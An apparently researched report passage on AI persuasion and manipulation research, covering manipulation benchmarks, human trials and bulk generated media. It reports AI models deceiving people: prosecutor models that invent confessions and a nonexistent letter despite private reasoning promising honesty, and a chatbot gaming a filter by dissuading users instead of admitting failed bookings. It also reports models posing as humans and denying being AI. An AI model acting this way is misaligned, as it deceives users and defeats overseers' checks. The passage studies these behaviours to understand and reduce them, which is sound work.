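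*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 existing models, including several large commercial ones. Each model played an assistant with a hidden objective in 1,000 conversations with a simulated user, and an AI judge scored it for 15 kinds of manipulation. The four models with the highest scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also among the five most capable in the comparison, according to a public ranking. The other model in that top five, GPT-5.4, scored much lower on manipulation.

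This test measures what models do with a hidden objective, so it doesn't show how training for persuasion affects them. But it is evidence against the idea that greater ability alone makes models honest. GPT-5.4's result suggests that a developer's training choices matter more, and Yue and colleagues think so too.

### What reduced the deception

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies against the stubborn juror. The simplest was a prompt that listed all 42 strategies and forbade the misaligned ones. Before any further training, this cut the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. They also fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations in which the auditor had found nothing misaligned. When GPT-5.4-mini had written these conversations, the number fell by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger one.

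The models soon went back to misaligned strategies under both remedies once the outcome-only training began, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. In an assault case from 1849, a prosecutor with the full list of rules noted in its private reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented a threatening letter that didn't exist. It dated the letter 1 November and said this was a week before the assault, which had happened on 3 November.

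Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a game:

$$r = (\mu_3 - \mu_0) + 0.1\, r_f - 0.3 \times \text{number of misaligned strategies}$$

In the earlier invented example, the made-up confession raised the reward from 0.5 to 0.8. The penalty subtracts 0.3 for the fabrication, which cancels the gain from the juror. The table shows the results after 200 steps of this training.

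| Training with the penalty | Misaligned strategies, smaller and larger model | Belief shift, smaller and larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | −57% and −55% | +27% and +26% |
| Rules, plus demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | −72% and −61% | +31% and +49% |

The models still became more persuasive, but by less than under the outcome-only reward, which had raised the belief shift by about 75% and 130%. The demonstrations helped because they gave the models honest techniques that still earned reward under the penalty. Combining the demonstrations with the penalty brought these small models to roughly the same balance of persuasion and honesty as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

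In the stolen clothes case, a prosecutor trained this way based its argument on the clothes being found under a bed and the defendants' false statements to the police. It did not invent a confession. After two speeches, the juror put the chance of guilt at 82%, so an honest argument could also win.

The penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, possibly because each strategy incurs a penalty of 0.3 only once per game, however often the prosecutor uses it. After one fabricated claim, further fabrications in that game add no penalty. Penalising each claim might work better, though Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

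They also trained the models to recognise fabrications, on the theory that a model that can recognise a false claim will avoid making it. The models became almost perfect at spotting false claims when asked, but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. This training may have brought their behaviour closer to lying, since they could now identify such claims as false and the reward for making them hadn't changed.

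A penalty also works only as well as the system that detects the offence. Williams and colleagues found this when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This tactic also avoided admitting that the booking had failed, and the filter missed it more often.

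Wei and colleagues' penalty has the same weakness, because the model that applied it also measured how well it had worked. Their human check is somewhat reassuring because it included some games by penalised prosecutors, but it covered only 30 games in all. Their list of acceptable strategies also includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and cues that work without the listener noticing, several of which El-Sayed and colleagues would probably call manipulative.

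The list of misaligned strategies doesn't include leaving out inconvenient facts. In its first two speeches, the penalised prosecutor in the clothes case never mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. A juror expects a prosecutor to be selective, but a customer may not expect it of a shop's assistant. The reply that quotes the £300 repair and omits the 2% failure rate fabricates nothing, and this penalty probably wouldn't apply to it.

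## How strongly do people respond in controlled experiments?

Only experiments with people can show how strongly people respond, because simulated jurors and customers respond as their instructions and training lead them to. Most experiments with people follow the design of the "levers" study, in which participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a short conversation.

### How researchers measure a response

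The raw movement from the first rating to the second can mislead, because people's answers also change when they have thought about a question for longer, or when they mark the scale a little differently the second time. Researchers therefore assign participants at random to the persuasive conversation or to a control condition. In large groups, random assignment makes the two sides alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a difference beyond chance must come from the conversation. The effect is

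$$\text{effect} = \text{average final belief after persuasion} - \text{average final belief in the control condition}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start by rating a policy at 50 on average. Those who hear arguments for it finish at 62, and those who chat about cooking finish at 52. The effect of the arguments is 10 points rather than 12, because ratings also rose by 2 points in the cooking group.

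The meaning of a measured effect depends on the control condition. Comparing a persuasive chatbot with a chat about cooking measures its full persuasive effect, while comparing it with a one-sided leaflet measures only how much more it persuades than the leaflet. A chatbot that does no better than the leaflet may still have changed many minds, because the leaflet may have changed just as many.

When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as signing a petition, researchers often report an odds ratio. If 40% of people sign after talking to a chatbot and 30% sign after reading a leaflet, the odds are 40 to 60 and 30 to 70, and their ratio is

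$$\frac{40/60}{30/70} \approx 1.56$$

The odds are 56% higher, although only ten more people in every hundred signed.

Participants risk nothing by stating a belief, so some researchers also give them something to lose. They might pay a bonus and ask whether the participant wants to donate part of it. The donation can be real, or participants can believe it is and learn the truth afterwards. Both versions can measure a decision as long as participants believe the donation is real. However, ethics committees rarely allow researchers to put more than a few pounds at risk.

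### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, finance and health. About a third turned over a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which also promoted one side. Half of this second group talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the other half to a version given only a hidden goal.

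Participants made choices that appeared to have real stakes, although the campaign groups, funds and supplements involved were all invented. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give part of a $3 bonus (or a local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real-looking bonus on their decision. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could trade their bonus for a trial supply.

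Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved further in the direction it already leaned, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or cards favoured. The table shows where they found clear differences.

| Subject | Beliefs strengthened | Beliefs flipped | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both produced more willingness to sign a petition, but not more donations |
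| Finance | Both beat the cards, and the version with tactics did best | Both beat the cards | Both led more people to stake their bonus, but not to seek advice |
| Health | The version with only a goal did worse than the cards | The version with tactics beat the other version and the cards | No clear difference |

A separate language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when that model was given only a goal, with no instruction to manipulate. The higher rate made no clear difference to how many people changed their beliefs about policy or agreed to sign a petition.

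One likely reason is that most replies from both versions consisted of ordinary argument. Even when the instructions were to manipulate, about 70% of replies contained none of the eight cues. If the arguments were the main reason people were persuaded, adding guilt trips to some replies would change little.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned another group or cast doubt on their surroundings. Fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so a high cue count could consist largely of tactics that didn't help. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues tested many of them without adjusting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. The model may also have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

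A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025), 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI system's help. A system with a simple manipulative goal swayed them about as much as one equipped with established psychological tactics.

The cards worked unusually well on health, perhaps because participants took them for focus-group reviews, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and the policy cards like summaries of search results. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. So although the model did worse than the cards on health, the result doesn't show that people resist manipulation about their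 health.

Responses in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), from a separate project, also measured both beliefs and actions. Chatbots tried to persuade 14,779 people, some of whom could sign real petitions or give money to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on both beliefs and behaviour, but the two kinds of effect weren't correlated, so a change in belief is a poor guide to whether people will act. All eight strategies designed to prompt action did so better than the strategy that had worked best on beliefs.

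### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The results above don't show whether a machine is more persuasive than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Hackenburg also led the "levers" study, and both studies involved the UK government's AI Security Institute.

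In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, then exchanged text messages with a person or one of several leading language models, without learning which. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. In the control condition, people chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The models had instructions to argue using information, the approach that had done best in the "levers" study.

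The human side had strong incentives and support. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the proposals. After losing, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the model, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

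| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The proposals a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 further hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

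Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each person in the ordinary, tournament and debating groups, and none exceeded the models' average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to do it, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished (0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits it argued about as well as very good, well-prepared humans, so the models' lead came from how much they could write in the time. They would have the same advantage in a real chat, but a campaign's staff could narrow it by pasting in prepared text, which the experiment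 didn't allow.

The limit on the model's length and speed reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had made things up. But a reader who gets 294 words at once also has less time to think of objections, and the experiment can't fully separate this effect from that of the number of claims.

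In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, conversations with the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The donations were real money, but an unexpected £1 is easier to give up than a monthly direct debit. Fundraisers who rely on their voice and manner may also be least persuasive in a text chat.

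### Why an earlier review found a tie

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. To compare results measured on different scales, they divided each difference between AI and human persuaders by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. The combined difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which could easily be due to chance. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be half a point.

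The results behind the average differed a lot, and about three-quarters of the variation between them was beyond what chance would produce. The kind of model, the format and the subject together seemed to explain most of it, but this is weak evidence because three factors can easily fit only 12 results.

This tie is compatible with the debaters' defeat. The review covers work that appeared between 2023 and May 2025, some of which used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Seven of the 12 results compared single written messages, in which a model can't answer objections or overwhelm a reader with facts. The review also included Salvi and colleagues' debates, where GPT-4 wrote only a sentence or two at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models in open-ended text conversations, the format that suits them best. Their result is the better guide to current chatbots in that format. In the review,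 older models writing short messages had no such lead.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people took a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could outdo human persuaders who were offered money for succeeding. The models' advantage was more consistent when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones.

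### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a famous politician. A team led by David Rand of Cornell University tested whether chatbots could change opinions of candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find* describes the American part, in which 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate than on those who already supported that candidate.

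*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. The American shift was probably smaller because people had made up their minds about Trump long before. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that opinions moved by 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs, which fits this guess because fewer people have firm views on that subject.

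A shift of a few points on a scale doesn't necessarily change a vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* cites Rand as saying that about one participant in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a different voting intention afterwards. Those shares would be large enough to decide a close election if they carried over to real voters. But these were intentions reported straight after a conversation, before anyone had tried to win the participants back.

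### Does truth have an advantage?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether true claims, which have more good evidence behind them, are easier to defend in practice than false ones. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A fact-checking program rated 91% of these theories as false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and in most of the experiments its instructions allowed it to lie.

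The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. A false claim here is one that the program scored below 40 out of 100 for accuracy.

| Chatbot | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
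| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they lowered it. GPT-4o's safeguards made hardly any difference, since the standard version, with safeguards in place, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. In the first experiment, participants who saw arguments for the conspiracy rated them as stronger than other participants rated the arguments against it, and more of the information was new to them.

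In the same experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. Arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing a theory debunked reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Hearing it promoted raised that proportion by about 9 points at most, and the increase could be due to chance. The difference may be because people worry about looking foolish in public, although participants never actually posted anything.

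Instructing GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments cut its power to promote conspiracies by nearly two-thirds and left its power to debunk them almost intact. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. In the rest, the model still argued for the theory but had only 64% of its usual effect.

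Truth has an advantage only when something makes the speaker stick to it. A chatbot limited to true claims can still argue against a false theory, but it loses much of its material for promoting one. Listeners don't enforce this limit, at least in a short conversation, because the chatbot makes claims faster than they can check them. GPT-5.2 kept to the limit without being told to. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations, and belief fell by 14 points.

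Instructing a model to be accurate doesn't prevent paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The restricted GPT-4o could still stress suspicious facts and leave out their innocent explanations. Belief rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims.

People can accept a story while doubting its details. In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,360 deceptive messages from four families of language models into eight strategies and tested them on 602 people. Two strategies worked especially well. One was distorting or omitting information. For instance, a model arguing for cultured meat cited a study to claim an 82% to 87% cut in greenhouse gas emissions, but left out that such a cut isn't yet technically possible. The other was exploiting uncertainty, for example by appealing to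 future risks that nobody can disprove.

These messages changed people's views more when they contradicted what the person already thought. This may be partly because someone who already agrees has less room to move. People who knew or cared little about the topic were more susceptible, as were those who did poorly on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers. Yeo and colleagues then asked ten people to think aloud while reading. Several distrusted particular statistics but still found the overall argument plausible. If this is common, flagging a false figure may not undo the impression it helped create.

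Direct corrections undid chatbots' persuasion in Costello and colleagues' experiments. After a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points after the correction, leaving participants almost 6 points less convinced than when they had started. One participant began 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, was 99% sure after talking to ordinary GPT-4o, and was 10% sure after the correction. But most people who believe a falsehood never get a correction like this one, which came at once, covered every false claim and opened with an admission of deceit.

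### A week of friendly messages

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a machine could win someone's trust over days, which conversations of a few minutes can't show. The researchers were motivated by scams in which criminals spend weeks befriending a victim before proposing a fake investment. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text two new acquaintances every day for a week. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was a language model posing as a person. On the last day, each acquaintance asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

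Of the 22 people who finished the experiment described in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026), 46% did what the model asked and 18% did what the human asked. They rated their trust in the model at an average of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the human. They sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and several described it as an unusually good listener. One volunteer asked the model whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its denial.

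The difference in trust is fairly convincing (P = 0.007), because each volunteer rated both acquaintances. The difference in installations, about ten people against four, is much weaker evidence. On an exact test, it would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all four who installed the human's app had also installed the model's. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the model recommended a productivity app that, in Greenberg's account, it claimed to have written. Greenberg explains that identical requests might have made the volunteers suspicious, but someone may try a friend's own app as a favour and ignore a game.

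The human partners weren't real scammers, who have months of practice and often work under threat. They took part as one of their ordinary work duties, while the model could respond attentively all day. The comparison is fair for judging what a criminal could automate, but it doesn't show whether the model was better at winning trust or just spent more time on it. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. Gressel and colleagues make the same point and don't treat the 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money.

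### How much of a belief shift would survive outside the experiment?

Most of these studies measured beliefs within minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the same proposals again five to ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

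A remaining effect of 1.9 points is small but surprising for one 14-minute chat. It suggests that participants weren't just giving the answer the researchers seemed to want. Whether the effects of many conversations would add up is unknown, and that matters more for a chatbot someone uses every day than for a canvasser they meet once.

The participants were also paying attention, because somebody was paying them to. Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging at all. Suppose that, outside a study, a political chatbot moves those who stay by 13 points, but only one recipient in 20 stays. If the others don't move at all, the average across everyone it contacts is

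$$\frac{13}{20} = 0.65 \text{ points}$$

A scammer needs only the one who stays, so the same arithmetic is less comforting there.

Participants also usually heard only one side, whereas a voter in an election might hear from both parties' chatbots on the same evening. Costello and colleagues' corrections are the closest these studies come to a rival message, and they easily overcame the claims they opposed. But the correction always came last, and participants had just been told that the opposing chatbot had lied. The result may not hold for two campaigns with equally good chatbots and no agreed set of facts.

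Measuring a belief shift also doesn't show how it came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts a participant who weighed good evidence the same as one who gave in to a guilt trip. Someone who supports a policy after reading 37 claims may have learned a great deal, or may have had no time to check them.

Tarsney's test would separate the two according to what the person would believe under semi-ideal conditions. The conspiracy experiments come close to this test. Participants who learned which claims were false ended up believing the conspiracy less than they had at the start, so the first conversation had moved them away from the view they held once they knew more. But the second conversation was also a chatbot's attempt at persuasion, and it lasted only minutes, which is too short for a hard question. For a tax policy or a choice between two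 investments, researchers would have to correct the false claims, supply whatever the chatbot had left out, and then wait to see what people ended up believing.

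## What changes when images, voices and messages are generated in bulk?

Participants in persuasion experiments mostly exchange text with a single chatbot for a few minutes. Outside these experiments, people scroll past hundreds of pictures, clips and messages a day, and the software that selects them records how people respond. In *Society of the Psyop, Part 2* (2024), the artist Trevor Paglen argues that people once looked at pictures, that computers then began to analyse pictures, and that media now measure a viewer's reactions and adjust themselves to produce the desired ones.

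A *psyop*, or psychological operation, is a military or intelligence effort to influence what people believe and do. Psyops used to require ships, aircraft and highly trained specialists. In *Society of the Psyop, Part 3* (2024), Paglen describes today's versions as "cheap, scalable, automated". His 2026 book, *How to See Like a Machine*, adds that images are turning from representations, which tell the viewer about something, into "activations", which make something happen, as when a speed camera's photograph triggers a fine.

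### How much of this is documented?

Parts of Paglen's history are well documented. In 1953 the CIA began MKULTRA, a mind-control research programme with at least 149 subprojects. The agency destroyed most of the records in 1973, but nearly 20,000 documents survived. They show that the CIA funded the computer scientist Woody Bledsoe to work on controlling animals remotely. The agency later paid him to develop face recognition.

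Paglen asks whether such research could program a mind or make people act against their will, and answers "yes", but his evidence is weaker than that. The memos he quotes on Bledsoe's work are about rats, burros and dogs, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether Bledsoe tried the method on people. Another scientist, José Delgado, produced movements and emotions in people, but he used electrodes in their brains. Paglen's description of social media as "electrode-like" is a metaphor.

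Paglen also tells the story of Palladium, a CIA system that intercepted Soviet radar signals, altered them and sent them back, so that radar operators saw aircraft that didn't exist. The system was real, but he admits in a note that he slightly fictionalised its part in the Cuban Missile Crisis because the exact timing is unknown.

Present-day media also have a feedback loop, but it can be slower and weaker than the one Paglen describes. Facebook's ad-writing model, for example, learned from past clicks in a single round and raised the click rate only modestly. Paglen also writes as if the media had their own beliefs and wishes, although in this case Facebook's owner wanted the clicks.

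Paglen's account of why the loop works is mostly interpretation. In *How to survive the age of AI, fake images and psyops* (Waite, 2026), an interview about the book, he wonders why anyone watches 15-second clips of people eating spaghetti. He suspects "something neurological", which is a guess. He thinks marketers, magicians and intelligence officers keep finding the same techniques because they all study how to manipulate perception, so he doubts that the people who build feeds consciously copy psyops. Training on measured responses could also lead to the same techniques without anyone having studied them.

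### What images, voices and video add to text

To believe a written statement, a reader has to trust its writer. A photograph seems to require less trust, because a camera normally has to be present at an event to record it. Critics call this connection between an image and its subject *indexical*. Forgers have always exploited it. Stalin's officials, for example, erased purged colleagues from group portraits. But as Waite points out, faking a photograph used to take enough time and effort that people could safely assume most photographs were authentic.

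People recognise each other by voice, so someone who hears her brother on the phone doesn't usually ask for proof that it is him. A cloned voice gives the listener a false reason to think that a particular person is speaking, and she may then believe the message because of what she knows about that person.

People are poor at telling generated media from real media. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 56 papers on the subject. Participants usually saw or heard a mixture of real and generated items and had to say which were which, so guessing would be right half the time.

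| Kind of media | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Text | 52% |
| Images, mainly faces | 53% |
| Video | 57% |
| Audio | 62% |

Overall accuracy averaged about 56%, and none of these figures was clearly better than guessing. Most of the studies tested software now several years old, so people may do worse with current fakes. In a 2025 study of cloned voices, Sarah Barrington and colleagues found that listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

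These tests make fakes both easier and harder to spot than in everyday life. Participants know that some of the items are fake, so they look more carefully than someone glancing at a phone. But they usually lack context. Outside the test, a person who gets a strange call from her brother can ring him back on his usual number.

A fraud against the engineering firm Arup shows how generated video can overcome suspicion. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all generated by the fraudsters. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

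The employee doubted the written message, so it failed. The call worked because it looked like an independent check on the message, although the same people controlled both. This fits Jones' Lemma, the military maxim that a deceiver gains by controlling more of the target's channels of information.

Generated video can influence viewers without fooling them. PolitiFact reported that in 2026 a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. Some viewers will treat such an ad as a cartoon, but it can still make them dislike the candidate, which may be all the sponsor wants. Detection rates are a poor measure of that kind of response.

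### A different message for each person

Writing a million different letters used to take thousands of people. A language model can write them cheaply, so a sender no longer has to choose between reaching many people and addressing each one individually.

Tailoring arguments to individuals appears to add little persuasive effect, at least in political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues' "levers" study put the gain at less than half a point out of 100, and the UK AI Security Institute, some of whose researchers worked on that study, doesn't count personalisation among the strongest levers. Campaigns may hope for a larger gain. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, says the data that AI companies gathered during the 2026 campaign will help them aim later ads at very narrow audiences. Such targeting will help only if those audiences respond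 best to different ads.

Fraudsters use personal information differently. The people who attacked Arup needed to know who the employee's boss was and what he looked and sounded like, not which arguments suited the employee's personality. The small effects in political experiments therefore don't show how well impersonation works.

Individualized messages are also harder for outsiders to check. A journalist can read a leaflet that went to a million homes and point out its errors. If each home gets a different text, even the sender may not have read it, and the recipient may be the only person who ever does.

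### Many accounts that look like public opinion

One operator can also use a model to write as hundreds of people. To see why this might work, suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then reads five posts supporting it, apparently from unconnected people, and treats each post as twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, her new odds are

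$$\frac{1}{4} \times 2^5 = 8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of about 89%. If one person wrote all five posts and would have written them whether the claim was true or not, they are no evidence at all, and she should still be at 20%. The false accounts mislead her about how many independent people agree, even if each post contains only opinions. (The numbers are invented, and few readers would treat anonymous posts as such good evidence.)

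There is plenty of evidence that people try to persuade others with messages generated in bulk, but much less that it works. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, which found hundreds of *sockpuppets* (accounts that conceal who runs them) arguing against American export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that such anonymous accounts changed anyone's mind.

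He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and none scored above 2. Many operations have used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, and OpenAI could describe only the operations it had caught.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the AI accounts performed at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

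Linch contrasts this with an OpenAI test in which paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile. He takes the gap as a sign that laboratory tests can understate what a model could do without ethical limits. The false identities may have helped, but the two tests also differed in who judged the arguments and whether the writer could reply. People on r/ChangeMyView had already asked for counterarguments, so the AI accounts didn't have to win their attention.

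A false identity can exploit a real person's reputation. In November 2026, Nieman Lab excerpted an investigation by the Philadelphia site Billy Penn into several local news websites. On one of them, author pages for at least three real journalists showed other people's photographs and listed stories the journalists hadn't written. Billy Penn asked whether AI bots were running the sites.

### Cheap testing of variants

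Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 talk to Americans about immigration and schools, using one of four persuasive strategies with each participant. Researchers traditionally train actors to follow a script in this sort of experiment. GPT-4 could vary its arguments in real time while keeping the same tone and format, which Argyle and colleagues call extremely cost-efficient. A campaign could use the same method to compare approaches and choose its messages.

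However, a sender who can generate a hundred ads for almost nothing still has to show them to people. With 1,000 viewers for each ad, the test needs 100,000 viewers, and the winner may simply have been lucky. Suppose all 100 ads are equally good and each viewer has a 5% chance of responding. The standard deviation of an ad's measured response rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.7\%$$

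If 100 equally effective ads average about 5% in a test, the best result will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations higher, or 6.7%. The sender would think the winning ad was a third better than the rest when it was no better. A second test would reveal the mistake, but it would need new viewers.

Large platforms can test many variants because they have billions of impressions. A small campaign can now have AI write the variants, but it still needs enough impressions to find out which one works.

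### When people start to doubt real evidence

Fakes can also affect people who never believe one. Paglen remembers following the news on Twitter the day after the United States began air strikes on Iran. He noticed that he was assuming everything was fake and searching for something real, instead of looking for fakes to discard as he had before. He calls this change the "indexical flip".

His experience is one person's, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe. If he took it, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will appear. If he didn't, the only possible video is a fake. When fakes are rare, with a 1% chance of appearing, a video is 50 times more likely if the politician is guilty, and the viewer who sees one should become about 93% sure:

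$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.50}{0.01} = 12.5$$

If the chance of a fake rises to 25%, the same video is only twice as likely if he is guilty:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.50}{0.25} = 0.5$$

The viewer should now be only 33% sure, even if this particular video is real. She has lost a good way of finding out about the bribe, even though nobody has deceived her about it. A guilty politician benefits, because he can call a real recording fake and be believed. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the *liar's dividend*.

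Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won more support than those who stayed silent or apologised. The denial helped when participants read about the scandal, but didn't clearly help when they saw it on video. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing generated video was common, so the result might be different now.

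Paglen gives the example of the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. People argued over what the consequences should be but accepted that the abuse had happened. He isn't sure they would accept it today. The photographs weren't the only evidence, though, and a viewer who no longer trusts an image alone can still ask who took it, whether other sources agree and whether anyone involved has confirmed it. These checks take more work, possibly too much for someone scrolling through a feed.

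### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterms were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

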